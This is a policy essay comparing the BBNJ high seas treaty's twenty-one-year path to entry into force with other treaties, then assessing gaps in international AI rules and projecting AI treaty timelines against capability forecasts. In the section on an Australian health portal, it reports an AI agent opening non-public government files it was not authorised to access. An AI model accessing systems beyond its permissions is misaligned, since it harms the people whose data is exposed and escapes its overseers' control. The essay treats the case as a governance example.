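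The measures also did not address most of the growing pressures. They covered bottom trawling and waters with little or no fishing, while drifting longlines accounted for most of the recorded fishing hours and probably killed far more sharks. None of them covered patents on marine genes, and mining remained the Seabed Authority's responsibility.

The partial measures probably did weaken the case for a treaty in the early years, since several delegations, including Norway's, preferred to rely on regional bodies. But Norway had changed its mind by 2015, and support for a treaty grew after the OSPAR areas took effect. The measures therefore can't explain much of the delay after 2011.

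Delegates knew of these examples when they wrote the treaty. The Antarctic commission served mainly as a warning, since the long dispute over the Ross Sea showed how a consensus rule could delay a protected area, and the treaty allows a three-quarters vote. OSPAR and the north-east Atlantic fisheries commission had agreed in 2014 to keep each other informed about the areas they protect, which resembles the treaty's duty to consult existing bodies. I would not call either example a direct source for the treaty.

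The central Arctic approach, which keeps an area closed until science supports opening it, had less influence on the treaty. The treaty lets a new activity begin once the responsible government has assessed and approved it.

### One per cent

When the treaty entered into force, protected areas covered about 1 per cent of the high seas. Zhivkoplias and colleagues put the waters beyond national jurisdiction at 64 per cent of the ocean's surface, or roughly 230 million square kilometres, so the protected part was about 2.3 million square kilometres. The Ross Sea area makes up around two-thirds of that, and boats may still fish in part of it. Counting the central Arctic would more than double the protected share, but it is usually left out because the agreement covering it restricts only fishing. To protect 30 per cent of the high seas, governments would need about 43 more areas the size of the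 Ross Sea area.

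## Where the twenty-one years went, and how other treaties compare

The BBNJ Agreement entered into force 7,731 days after the General Assembly set up the Working Group. The table divides that period into five stages. Dates up to adoption come from the United Nations' history of the talks.

| Stage | From | To | Days | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding to develop a binding treaty | 17 November 2004 | 19 June 2015 | 3,866 | 50% |
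| Preparing the conference | 19 June 2015 | 24 December 2017 | 919 | 12% |
| Negotiating and adopting the text | 24 December 2017 | 19 June 2023 | 2,003 | 26% |
| Reaching 60 ratifications | 19 June 2023 | 19 September 2025 | 823 | 11% |
| Fixed wait | 19 September 2025 | 17 January 2026 | 120 | Under 2% |

Half of the twenty-one years had passed before states agreed to write a treaty. Ratification took 823 days, only 11 per cent of the total, and no state could ratify during the first 93 days because the treaty had not yet opened for signature.

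More frequent meetings of the Working Group might have shortened the first stage, but not all of that time was wasted. A conference called in 2004 would have had to settle the dispute that divided the European Union and the G77 until June 2011, so some of the 3,866 days would have moved to the negotiating stage instead. That dispute doesn't justify the 1,477 days between the 2011 package and the decision to develop a treaty. They make up 19 per cent of the whole period, more than ratification and the fixed wait together.

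The pandemic lengthened the negotiating stage by about two years. Without it, that stage would have lasted about three and a half years, and the first stage would have taken up 55 per cent of the total.

### Other starting points

The Environmental Law Institute's *Charting New Waters* counts nearly three decades without a coherent system for the high seas, starting from November 1994, when UNCLOS took effect. Extending the count to January 2026 gives just over 31 years, about two-thirds of them before the 2015 decision. But nobody was negotiating a treaty in the 1990s, so this count measures how long the gap lasted more than how long states worked on closing it. Starting from the Assembly's resolution of 23 December 2003 on threatened ecosystems would add only 330 days to the twenty-one years.

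Other accounts start much later. Ackerson's *Governing the Unowned Ocean* describes over five years of negotiations followed by nearly three years of ratification, which leaves out everything before the conference. Counted from December 2017, the treaty took eight years, and ratification and the fixed wait before entry into force took up 32 per cent of that time, compared with 12 per cent of the full twenty-one years. Most of the delay came before ratification, at the United Nations, but a reader who starts in 2017 will look for it in national parliaments.

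The treaty took 10.6 years to enter into force after the June 2015 decision to negotiate it. That decision is the best starting point for comparisons, because most treaties have a dated decision to negotiate, while the first discussions are often hard to date. Long preliminary discussions are not unusual. A witness told a Canadian parliamentary committee, in testimony on openparliament.ca, that discussions on regulating the arms trade began around 2000 to 2002. Another ten years of work followed before the intensive negotiations of 2012 and 2013.

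### Seven other treaties

Three of the treaties compared below deal with the atmosphere. The 1987 Montreal Protocol phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The 1997 Kyoto Protocol set limits on developed countries' greenhouse gas emissions, and the 2015 Paris Agreement requires each party to submit its own climate plan. The 1986 notification convention requires states to warn others of a nuclear accident that could spread radiation across borders. The Pandemic Agreement, which members of the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted in 2025, covers pandemic preparation and response.

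| Treaty | Decision to negotiate | Decision to adoption | Adoption to entry into force | Ratifications needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBNJ Agreement | June 2015 | 8.0 years | 2.6 years | 60 |
| UNCLOS | December 1970 | 11.4 years | 12.5 years | 60 |
| Fish Stocks Agreement | December 1992 | 2.6 years | 6.4 years | 30 |
| Montreal Protocol | March 1985 | 2.5 years | 1.3 years | 11, with two-thirds of world consumption |
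| Notification convention | May 1986 | 4 months | 1 month | 3 |
| Kyoto Protocol | April 1995 | 2.7 years | 7.2 years | 55, with 55% of developed countries' emissions |
| Paris Agreement | December 2011 | 4.0 years | 11 months | 55, with 55% of world emissions |
| Pandemic Agreement | December 2021 | 3.5 years | Not in force | 60 |

Of the treaties compared here, only UNCLOS took longer than the BBNJ Agreement to go from a decision to negotiate to an adopted text. After adoption, the BBNJ Agreement entered into force much faster than UNCLOS, the Fish Stocks Agreement and the Kyoto Protocol, but more slowly than the Montreal Protocol, the Paris Agreement and the notification convention.

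UNCLOS took so long to enter into force largely because most industrial states objected to its seabed mining rules, which states changed in the 1994 agreement. The sixtieth ratification came only in November 1993, and the convention took effect twelve months later, as its terms required.

Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, say that Kyoto took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force, though the second figure was closer to seven. Kyoto needed ratifications from states with a large enough share of emissions. After the United States refused to join, it could not take effect without Russia, which gave Russia bargaining power. *Environmental ratification moves* (2024), a statistical study of environmental treaties, cites reports that Russia ratified Kyoto to gain admission to the World Trade Organization.

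The Paris Agreement took effect 328 days after adoption, according to dates in the treaty database of WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency. Its negotiators minimized legal obligations so that the US president could join without a Senate vote. Cihon and his co-authors think this gave up a lot of substance, and the United States later withdrew anyway.

Countries cannot yet sign or ratify the Pandemic Agreement because they have not finished its annex, according to Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations* (2026), a repost of a WHO statement. Negotiators left the hardest subject to this annex, which is meant to ensure that countries quickly share dangerous pathogens and their genetic sequences, and that they get fair access to the resulting vaccines and treatments.

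WHO member states missed their first target of May 2026 for agreeing on how to share pathogens and the benefits from them. Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing* reports that talks in July also ended without agreement. Developed countries wanted to let users obtain genetic sequences anonymously, which would make it hard to establish who owed a share of the benefits. Delegates to the High Seas Treaty talks had argued over much the same problem with deep-sea genes.

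The September meeting brought positions closer but produced no consensus. Ramakrishnan (2026) reports in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, an article for the advocacy group Third World Network, that some delegations saw no reason to rush, given the stakes. In November, WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gave May 2027 as the new target.

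Even if they meet it, the first ratification will come about two years after adoption. The BBNJ Agreement avoided this delay by leaving the terms for sharing profits to the COP, so states could ratify before those terms were settled. The dispute is still unresolved, but it no longer keeps the rest of the treaty from taking effect.

### Whether ratification was slow

Most published assessments say the BBNJ Agreement was ratified quickly. An explainer from the University of Oxford (2026) describes "extraordinarily rapid" political momentum, with 93 ratifications in just over two years, though reaching that number took more than two and a half years. Guterres (2025), in *Secretary-General's press conference at Ocean Conference*, compared the treaty with UNCLOS, which took 12 years to enter into force, and called the expected pace "a record". Cremers, Rochette and Gordon (2025), in *The high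 seas biodiversity treaty*, report that ocean agreements have taken about eight years from signature to entry into force, twice the average for recent environmental treaties and more than three times as long as the BBNJ Agreement.

The Paris Agreement entered into force much faster than the High Seas Treaty. The 1994 agreement on seabed mining was also faster, taking two years from adoption with a threshold of 40 states. The High Seas Treaty was quicker than UNCLOS, but UNCLOS was slow.

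A few very slow treaties can raise an average enough to make an ordinary treaty look fast too. KEI's *Number of Countries to Enter into Force*, an undated table by a campaign group that works on intellectual property, lists the time from agreement to entry into force for about 50 treaties. For those not mainly about intellectual property, the mean is 3.4 years but the median is 1.9. The table gives the landmine treaty's entry into force as 2009 instead of 1999, and correcting this lowers the mean to 2.9 years but barely changes the median. The BBNJ Agreement took 2.6 years, longer than about two-thirds of the treaties with complete dates.

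But the median threshold in that group was only 20 ratifications, so it is fairer to compare how long treaties took to reach the same number. The BBNJ Agreement reached 30 ratifications just under two years after adoption, while the Fish Stocks Agreement took more than six years. The CBD was faster than both, reaching 30 and completing a further 90-day wait in 1.6 years. The BBNJ Agreement took about two years to reach 50 ratifications. The 1992 climate convention reached 50 and completed its wait in 1.9 years, and the 2001 Stockholm Convention on toxic chemicals took 3.0 years to do the same.

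*Environmental ratification moves* uses 4,467 dates on which states joined 51 environmental treaties. For each treaty, it gives the median delay between adoption and ratification among the states that joined. The medians range from 328 days for the Paris Agreement to 4,812 days, or about thirteen years, for a 1997 convention on shared rivers. Half of the BBNJ Agreement's 108 parties as of late November 2026 had joined within about 27 months of adoption. That is far closer to the Paris Agreement's median than to the rivers convention's, though the figure will rise as more states join.

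The main criticism is that the pace was uneven. ICAS, a research institute that studies relations between China and the United States, notes that the slower states often include major fishing and industrial powers worried about the economic effects on fishing and seabed mining. Because the threshold counted every state equally, the sixtieth ratification met it even though China and Japan had not joined. A threshold weighted by fishing effort, as Kyoto's was by emissions, might have delayed the treaty's entry into force until one of them did. Guterres also said at Nice that he would like things to move "much faster", although he was talking about ocean protection in general.

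Ratification was therefore fairly quick for a treaty that needed 60 states, though not exceptionally so, and it was slower among the states whose ships and companies matter most. If governments had matched the pace of the Paris Agreement, the treaty would have taken effect in May 2024, 615 days sooner. That would have cut the twenty-one years by 8 per cent, less than half as much as deciding in June 2011 to write the treaty would have.

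### What goes with speed

The notification convention was the fastest of these treaties and had nearly every advantage. The Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and states adopted the convention five months later. The drafters could build on guidelines that the International Atomic Energy Agency had published in 1985. The subject was narrow, mainly a duty to report an accident and supply information about it. Only three states had to accept the convention, and they could do so by signature alone, without ratification.

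A recent disaster does not guarantee a quick treaty, however. COVID-19 killed millions of people, and governments decided to negotiate a pandemic treaty about two years after the outbreak began. They wrote most of it quickly by the standards of the BBNJ talks, but they still disagreed about who should get the vaccines. Chernobyl raised no comparable dispute about dividing something valuable. No single disaster on the high seas put governments under pressure to act by a certain date.

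A treaty that depends on a few countries is easier to conclude if those countries want it. A small number of countries produced most of the chemicals covered by the Montreal Protocol, so negotiators could concentrate on them. The Kyoto Protocol also depended on a few countries, which let Russia delay it. Cihon and his co-authors compare two rounds of trade talks. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to cut tariffs by 26 per cent, while in the round that began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to cut them by 38 per cent. The later round also covered services and intellectual property, so the number of parties explains only part of the extra time.

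The same paper argues that agreement on new technologies is hard when a few states have much larger stakes or much more expertise than the others. This fits the dispute over marine genes, where a few countries held most of the patents.

An existing draft or framework saves time because delegates start with wording they can amend. The Montreal Protocol built on an ozone convention that states had adopted in 1985, and the Paris Agreement built on the 1992 climate convention. The BBNJ talks also had a parent treaty, UNCLOS, but delegates had no full draft for most of the negotiations.

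A narrow subject probably helps too, since the high seas treaty's four linked subjects gave delegates more to disagree about. But the Convention on the Rights of the Child, which covers subjects from schooling to criminal trials, took effect in less than ten months, according to KEI's table. How much governments stand to lose from a treaty may matter more than how many subjects it covers.

A lower threshold brings a treaty into force sooner if states ratify at the same pace, but its effect is hard to measure. In KEI's table, the intellectual property treaties had a median threshold of 5 ratifications and took a median of 3.6 years to enter into force, while the other treaties had a median threshold of 20 and took a median of 1.9 years. One possible reason is that negotiators set the threshold with the subject in mind. Diallo (2014), in the student paper *Explaining Variations in Treaty Entry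 into Force Thresholds*, argues that they set it higher where states could benefit from a treaty without joining.

At the other extreme, measures under the Antarctic Treaty have needed approval from every state with a vote at the meeting that adopted them. *Measuring the performance of Antarctic Treaty decision‐making* found that some recommendations of the early 1980s took up to 21 years to enter into force. A 1989 recommendation on environmental monitoring took 30 years.

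### The limits of the comparison

The seven treaties in the table were hand-picked and cannot prove any of this. They are well known partly because they were unusually fast, slow or important. The fastest also had several advantages, so we cannot tell how much each contributed. With five possible factors and only seven treaties, almost any explanation could fit. *Environmental ratification moves* warns against looking for a single cause even for one state's decision to ratify, because many of the relevant discussions are undocumented or secret.

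Larger samples offer some support for the view that ocean treaties are slow to enter into force. Korula (1992), in *Post-Negotiation Impasses in the Environmental Domain*, measured how long 61 environmental treaties adopted after 1972 took to enter into force for European countries. The overall average was 4.2 years, but atmospheric treaties averaged 2.5 years and river and marine pollution treaties averaged 5.2. She suggests that atmospheric treaties received more attention from the media, campaigners and scientists. An earlier study she cites found an average of 5.8 years for 33 international agreements.

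Korula also found that countries with more public concern about climate change accepted treaties sooner, with a correlation of −0.49. She had polling data for only 14 countries and the European Community, too few to put much weight on this result. Countries with more concern about local drinking water accepted treaties later, a stronger correlation that she had not expected.

Her sample leaves out treaties that had not entered into force, including UNCLOS, which had been pending for ten years, so it understates how long treaties take. A list of adopted treaties also excludes talks that have not produced a treaty, such as those on plastic pollution, whose August 2025 session in Geneva ended without an agreement.

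All of these larger samples begin at adoption or signature, so they can't be used to judge whether ten and a half years was an unusually long time to decide to write a treaty. For the BBNJ Agreement, the period after adoption made up only about 12 per cent of the twenty-one years.

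## What international rules on AI leave uncovered

Delegates to the ocean talks argued for years about whether the law had gaps or governments had neglected the law they had. People are now having the same argument about AI. By late November 2026, governments had one general treaty on AI, not yet in force, one binding regional law, and several forums and understandings that create no legal duties.

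### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature on 5 September 2024. Parties must ensure that the design, development and use of AI systems respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law (Council of Europe, 2024). Each party chooses its own measures and sets up its own independent body to oversee them.

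The convention needs only five ratifications to take effect, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, a Dutch government record, listed 20 states and the EU as signatories on 23 October 2026. Only the EU had ratified, at a ministerial meeting in Chișinău on 15 May, according to a Council of Europe notice (2026). If four more signatories ratified by 10 December, the convention would take effect on 1 April 2027. The low threshold has not made this treaty quick compared with the BBNJ Agreement, which collected 60 ratifications in the two years after it opened for signature.

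The Council of Europe's AI convention applies directly to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, each government decides whether to apply the convention's principles or take "other appropriate measures". The EU and Norway chose the principles, which the EU will apply through its own AI law. Ukraine chose other measures. Stoyanova's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* links this treatment of public and private actors to the setting in which states negotiated the convention.

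The convention does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, though those activities must still comply with international law. Research on systems not yet available for use is exempt unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. This exemption could matter a good deal because a company's most capable model may be one it has not released.

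Francesca Fanucci of the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law told SecurityWeek that the principles are "so overbroad and fraught with caveats" that she doubts anyone can enforce them. The enforcement provisions support her doubt. The parties' conference can only make recommendations. States must settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means they choose, whereas a party to the BBNJ Agreement can generally take another to court. Amendments need every party's acceptance. But the preamble allows for further instruments on specific issues, much as implementing agreements have added to UNCLOS.

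### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act of June 2024 is the strongest of the existing instruments. It covers general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, if companies offer them on the EU market, even if those companies are based elsewhere. Since August 2025, developers of these models have had to keep technical documentation, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

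Developers of models that pose "systemic risk" have further duties. The Act presumes this risk when training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer must test such a model, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these rules. It can demand information, evaluate a model, restrict it or withdraw it from the EU market, and fine the developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

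The EU AI Act does not apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. It also generally excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. A company that keeps a model out of the EU can avoid most of the Act's requirements.

### The UN bodies and the safety institutes

*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025) lists the UN's work on AI, which so far consists of advice, meetings and resolutions. In resolution 79/325 of August 2025, the General Assembly created a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 experts summarise existing research in an annual report that informs governments but does not prescribe policy. The dialogue lets every UN member discuss the subject, with meetings planned for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027.

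The resolution limits both bodies to non-military AI, and neither can adopt binding rules. Their position resembles that of the ocean Working Group, but that group was tasked with sending recommendations to the Assembly, and one of them eventually led to a treaty.

Several governments have also set up AI safety institutes, which measure the risks of advanced models. The United States brought them together in an international network in November 2024. The founding members included Australia, Japan, the United Kingdom and the EU, but not China. The institutes run joint tests and compare methods. The network cannot make a company hand over a model, so its members depend on national law or the company's consent for access.

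### Washington, Beijing and the companies

On 25 September 2026 the White House announced a dialogue with China on "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI. Beijing called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", but the two governments' statements, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), described nearly identical terms. The two sides would exchange views on risks and benefits and open a channel for AI incidents. The White House said the dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

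US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a November speech that the channel should let either government promptly warn the other of serious incidents. He also expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release. The Russian state outlet Sputnik quotes the speech in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). The September statements set no deadline for a warning and do not define an incident, so each government can decide what to report. Neither government appears to have announced a formal session of the dialogue by late November.

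Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent told CNBC the next day that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in all military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement after the talks included this commitment. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) gives Beijing's more general version, in which Xi called on both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control.

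Such an unwritten promise is hard to check, and "involved" could mean anything from choosing a target to pressing a button. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that unless governments define which decisions must stay with people, commanders under wartime pressure may come to rely on the machine's recommendation.

Trump signed the White House accord of 29 September 2026 with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It is voluntary, and no foreign government is a party. The Associated Press reported that month that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord matters abroad because people all over the world use these companies' products.

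### The files on an Australian portal

In June 2026 an AI agent from OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, opened non-public files on an Australian government health portal. An agent uses tools such as a web browser to carry out tasks without a person directing each step. OpenAI learned of the breach in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 10 to 40 days later and at least ten weeks after the breach.

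| Instrument or forum | Did it have to be told? | Could it investigate? | Could it order a change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention | No, not in force | No | No |
| EU AI Act | Possibly | Yes, if the model was on the EU market | Yes, for the EU market |
| UN panel and dialogue | No | No | No |
| Network of safety institutes | No | Only with cooperation | No |
| US–China dialogue | No, agreed later | No | No |
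| White House accord | No, signed later | No | No |

The EU entry depends on facts about the model and on what counts as a serious incident. The Act's definition covers deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. Opening files in Australia does not obviously fit any of these. A voluntary code that accompanies the Act also covers serious cybersecurity breaches, so it may have required OpenAI to report to the AI Office. The Office would have had no clear duty to pass that report on to the Australian government.

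The Council of Europe convention would have helped little even if it had been in force, because Australia has not signed it and the United States has not ratified it. If both had been parties, they would have had to exchange relevant information "as appropriate". The exemption for unreleased systems might have applied, depending on which model the agent used, but probably not if the files held personal health data, because the breach would then have affected the right to privacy.

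The 2001 Convention on Cybercrime comes closer to covering the case. It requires its parties, which include Australia and the United States, to criminalise intentional, unauthorised access to computers and to help each other's investigators. But the convention has no investigators of its own, and it may not apply if nobody at OpenAI intended the access.

Some international bodies in other fields have stronger powers. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) examines five security arrangements. The body that enforces the ban on chemical weapons can send inspectors to any member state. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites, but it can only report violations to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions. The 1972 ban on biological weapons has no inspections, and the Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme that only defectors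 revealed.

Inspection does not guarantee discovery either. An Iranian opposition group, not the Agency, exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002. No international body could order OpenAI to change its agent, but this is fairly normal, because states seldom give such bodies that much power over a private company. The lack of any duty to notify Australia is more unusual, since states accepted such a duty for nuclear accidents in the 1986 notification convention.

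### Four kinds of gap

No international reporting rule clearly applied to OpenAI's delay, so it did not breach one. In this respect the Australian case reflects a gap in the law rather than neglect. AI has the same four kinds of gap that existed at sea: a missing mandate, partial membership, single-sector mandates and a lack of coordination.

No global body has a mandate to receive reports of AI incidents, investigate them or set conditions for developing a powerful model. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh report that documented AI incidents rose from about 400 in 2019 to more than 7,900 in 2024. Their figures come from a monitor that relies on news reports, so the rise may partly reflect more press coverage. Without a system of official reports, nobody can tell how much of the rise is due to coverage.

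The rules have a similar gap for military AI. If the agent on the Australian portal had belonged to a defence ministry, the Council of Europe convention, the EU's law and the UN's two new bodies would all have excluded it. Separate UN talks cover autonomous weapons but not every military use of AI.

Neither China nor Russia has signed the Council of Europe convention, the clearest case of partial membership. The safety institutes' network began without China, and the US–China channel excludes all other countries, including those that an incident may harm. The White House accord covers no Chinese developers. More ratifications would widen the convention's membership but would not extend it to anything it exempts.

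The single-sector gap applies less neatly to AI. At sea, each body regulated an industry, such as fishing or mining, while AI bodies tend to divide the subject by type of concern. The Council of Europe covers human rights, the EU mainly covers products on its own market, and the cybercrime treaty covers criminal acts. An AI agent that opens health files raises questions under all three, but none fully covers the more basic question of why a company's system went where it should not and whether it will do so again.

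Coordination is also weak. The AI Office can receive an incident report and a safety institute can find a dangerous ability in a test, but no common procedure requires them to tell each other or the country at risk. The United States and China have not publicly agreed on what counts as an incident. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh rightly describe the system as fragmented, and they want the UN at its centre. China has also proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. The Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh report had contributors from Alibaba, Tencent and other Chinese companies and criticises export controls, so their preference for a forum where the United States has less influence is not surprising.

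### The view that existing rules are enough

The best argument against a new treaty is that AI has no equivalent of the high seas. Every company and data centre is in some state's territory, and that state can regulate it without other states' agreement, whereas a coastal state has no such power over a foreign trawler beyond its 200-mile limit. The US Congress could pass a law requiring OpenAI to report every breach within a day. China already has binding rules on generative AI services and on labelling what they produce. Australia can apply its own criminal and privacy law to what happens on computers in its territory, and it can set conditions for companies that sell AI services there.

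On this view, governments have the powers they need, and any failure to use them is neglect. Trump goes further and, in remarks VOA quotes, opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI because he thinks it would destroy AI's potential, though he also says AI has "some bad elements" that people must watch.

The argument is largely right about who could act, but less so about who has a reason to. OpenAI's home government has the most power over the company, but the harm in this case fell on Australia. The home government is in a similar position to a flag state, which profits from a ship and bears little of the damage it does elsewhere. Australia could punish a breach after learning of it, but would struggle to inspect a model in an American data centre before anything went wrong.

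Bilateral talks could cover more AI development than their critics allow, because most of the leading developers are in the United States and China. Two countries can also agree on strict terms. Wasil and colleagues describe how Washington and Moscow inspected each other's nuclear sites and exchanged data under the START treaties. But Russia halted inspections in 2022 and suspended its participation the next year, which shows how easily one side can stop such an arrangement. The US–China dialogue includes no comparable inspections. In *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, The Straits Times expected the two presidents to meet again in Miami in December but also reported unresolved disputes over AI chips.

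Standards and shared tests can spread without a treaty. The US standards agency, NIST, has published a framework for managing AI risks, and Singapore has issued guidance for companies that develop or use generative AI. A government can later make such documents binding, as some fisheries bodies did with the General Assembly's resolution on bottom trawling. Common standards would help most with the coordination gap, because institutes that test models in the same way can compare results. They would be less help to a country in Australia's position, which needs someone with a duty to tell it about a breach.

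## What the pace of the high seas treaty implies for AI

No published work appears to have compared the pace of the BBNJ talks with that of AI. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh come close in a table of lessons from other fields, which lists UNCLOS beside treaties on aviation and safety at sea. They conclude from these treaties that common standards and continuous oversight are valuable, but do not discuss how long the treaties took. *AI Language Models Could Both Help and Harm Equity in Marine Policymaking* (2024) treats AI as a tool for negotiators. It reports that a chatbot built for the study to answer questions about the BBNJ Agreement consistently praised the treaty's fairness on genetic resources. E-International Relations' *Why the High Seas Treaty is a Landmark Moment* (2025) calls the agreement a possible blueprint, but for places such as the Amazon rainforest rather than AI.

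This comparison therefore has no published source, and a single treaty cannot show how long another would take. The comparison only indicates when an AI treaty would become binding if states moved as fast as they did on the high seas treaty.

### The calendar

The table assumes that states open a process on AI on 1 January 2027. The projected timeline depends heavily on how much they have already agreed by then, so the table measures from four different points in the BBNJ record.

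| What states have on 1 January 2027 | Matching BBNJ date | Days to go | Treaty binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A group that may only study the subject | November 2004 | 7,731 | March 2048 |
| A decision to develop a binding treaty | June 2015 | 3,865 | August 2037 |
| A conference with a mandate to write the text | December 2017 | 2,946 | January 2035 |
| An adopted text | June 2023 | 943 | August 2029 |

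AI's current situation is close to the one in the top row, because the UN's new panel and dialogue can study and discuss AI but have no mandate to draft a treaty. The pandemic accounts for about two years of each of the first three figures. Without that delay, an AI treaty would become binding in early 2046, 2035 or early 2033, respectively.

A binding treaty may also take time to have any effect. Dawn's *High Seas Treaty redrawing global ocean rules* predicts that the BBNJ Agreement will be harder to carry out than to negotiate. The first protected area under the agreement could bind parties in May 2028 at the earliest, about 28 months after the agreement became binding. The same lag would move the January 2035 date to the spring of 2037.

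States have sometimes moved much faster. An AI treaty would become binding in late 2030 at the pace of the Montreal Protocol, and by the summer of 2027 at the pace of the 1986 convention on nuclear accidents. Both dates count from a decision to negotiate an AI treaty, which states have not yet made.

### What forecasters expect by then

Forecasters disagree about how capable AI will be on these dates. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters, people with strong records in prediction, when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive. It defined AGI strictly, as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming AGI arrives before 2100, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

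A treaty that binds in March 2048 would come about two years before the experts' date and a year after the superforecasters'. Those dates assume that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the median panellist gave that only an 80 per cent chance. The experts' answers therefore imply roughly a 40 per cent chance of AGI by 2050 (half of 80 per cent), though this estimate combines medians from separate questions. The institute also thinks recent test results show that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

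Other forecasters look at earlier milestones. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, studies when an "automated coder" could take over all the programming at a leading AI developer. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites a forecast by Lifland and others, whose median dates for AI that automates AI research range from 2028 to 2033. Of the four dates in the table, only August 2029 falls before the end of that range, and it applies only if states have already adopted a text.

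The two groups may both be right, because AI could automate programming many years before it outperforms professionals in every office job. But if the main danger comes from AI systems that speed up the development of their successors, even a treaty conference that opens in January 2027 with a full mandate could be too late.

### The conference in doublings

The length of the talks can also be measured by how many times AI's time horizon would double during them. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, often 50 per cent, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, found in *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. More recent estimates put the doubling time at about four months, and the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines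 Update* (April 2026) gives four to four and a half.

The BBNJ conference took 2,003 days, or about 66 months, to go from its mandate to an adopted text. In that time, the length of the tasks AI models can do would double about 9 times if it doubled every seven months, and about 16 times if it doubled every four. Starting from 16-hour tasks, nine doublings would reach tasks that take one person about four years of work, and sixteen would reach tasks that take more than 500 years.

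These figures express elapsed time in a different unit and do not forecast what AI will do. They depend on a trend drawn mostly from software tasks continuing unchanged, and METR already considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable. The choice between the two rates alone changes the result by a factor of 128. At one doubling every four months, the full twenty-one years would contain about 63 doublings, and the tasks would then take a person longer than the age of the universe.

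At that pace, the details of an AI treaty could go out of date before it was adopted. Many proposals limit the amount of computing that developers may use to train a model. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. Over 2,003 days it would fall by a factor of about 400. If delegates wrote a limit into their first draft and never changed it, the adopted treaty would allow models as capable as ones that would have needed about 400 times the limit when the talks began. This too assumes a steady trend, but a conference that goes on for years would have to keep revising its numbers.

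### Acting without a treaty

Some researchers conclude that governments should put their effort into something other than a treaty. Klein and Patrick, in a paper for the Carnegie Endowment (2024), favour many overlapping bodies with different members. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of recent proposals, explains that this approach would start with non-binding agreements and shared norms, which could lead to treaties later. *A Problem-Solving Approach to International AI Governance* (2026) questions whether international law is the right tool at all.

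National governments have moved faster than any treaty conference. *Defeatism on AI regulation is counter productive* notes that the EU, China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore all passed AI laws within three years. The post argues against the belief that AI treaties are impossible, but people who think treaties are unnecessary could cite the same examples.

Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* recounts how the United States acted within months in 2026. In April, the AI company Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from wide release because the model could carry out cyberattacks. The Trump administration then set up voluntary reviews of AI models before release. When Anthropic released a weaker version, the government used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using it, and the company had to disable both models.

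Chatham House argues that enforceable AI agreements are politically untenable for both the United States and China at present. In its view, the United States gains little from international limits because it hosts many of the largest AI companies and can regulate them at home, while China cannot accept a treaty that gives outsiders access to confidential model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Chatham House wrote this before the two governments announced their dialogue in September 2026, but that dialogue does not include inspections.

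The main reply is that one country's restraint does not last long on its own. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause. If the two countries made an agreement but did not enforce it elsewhere, it might last a couple of years before someone else caught up. These are rough guesses from 2025, but the reasoning holds for any lead that rivals can close. National measures also protect foreigners only by accident. The American export controls kept foreign users away from a model, but gave foreign governments no information about it and no say in what happened next.

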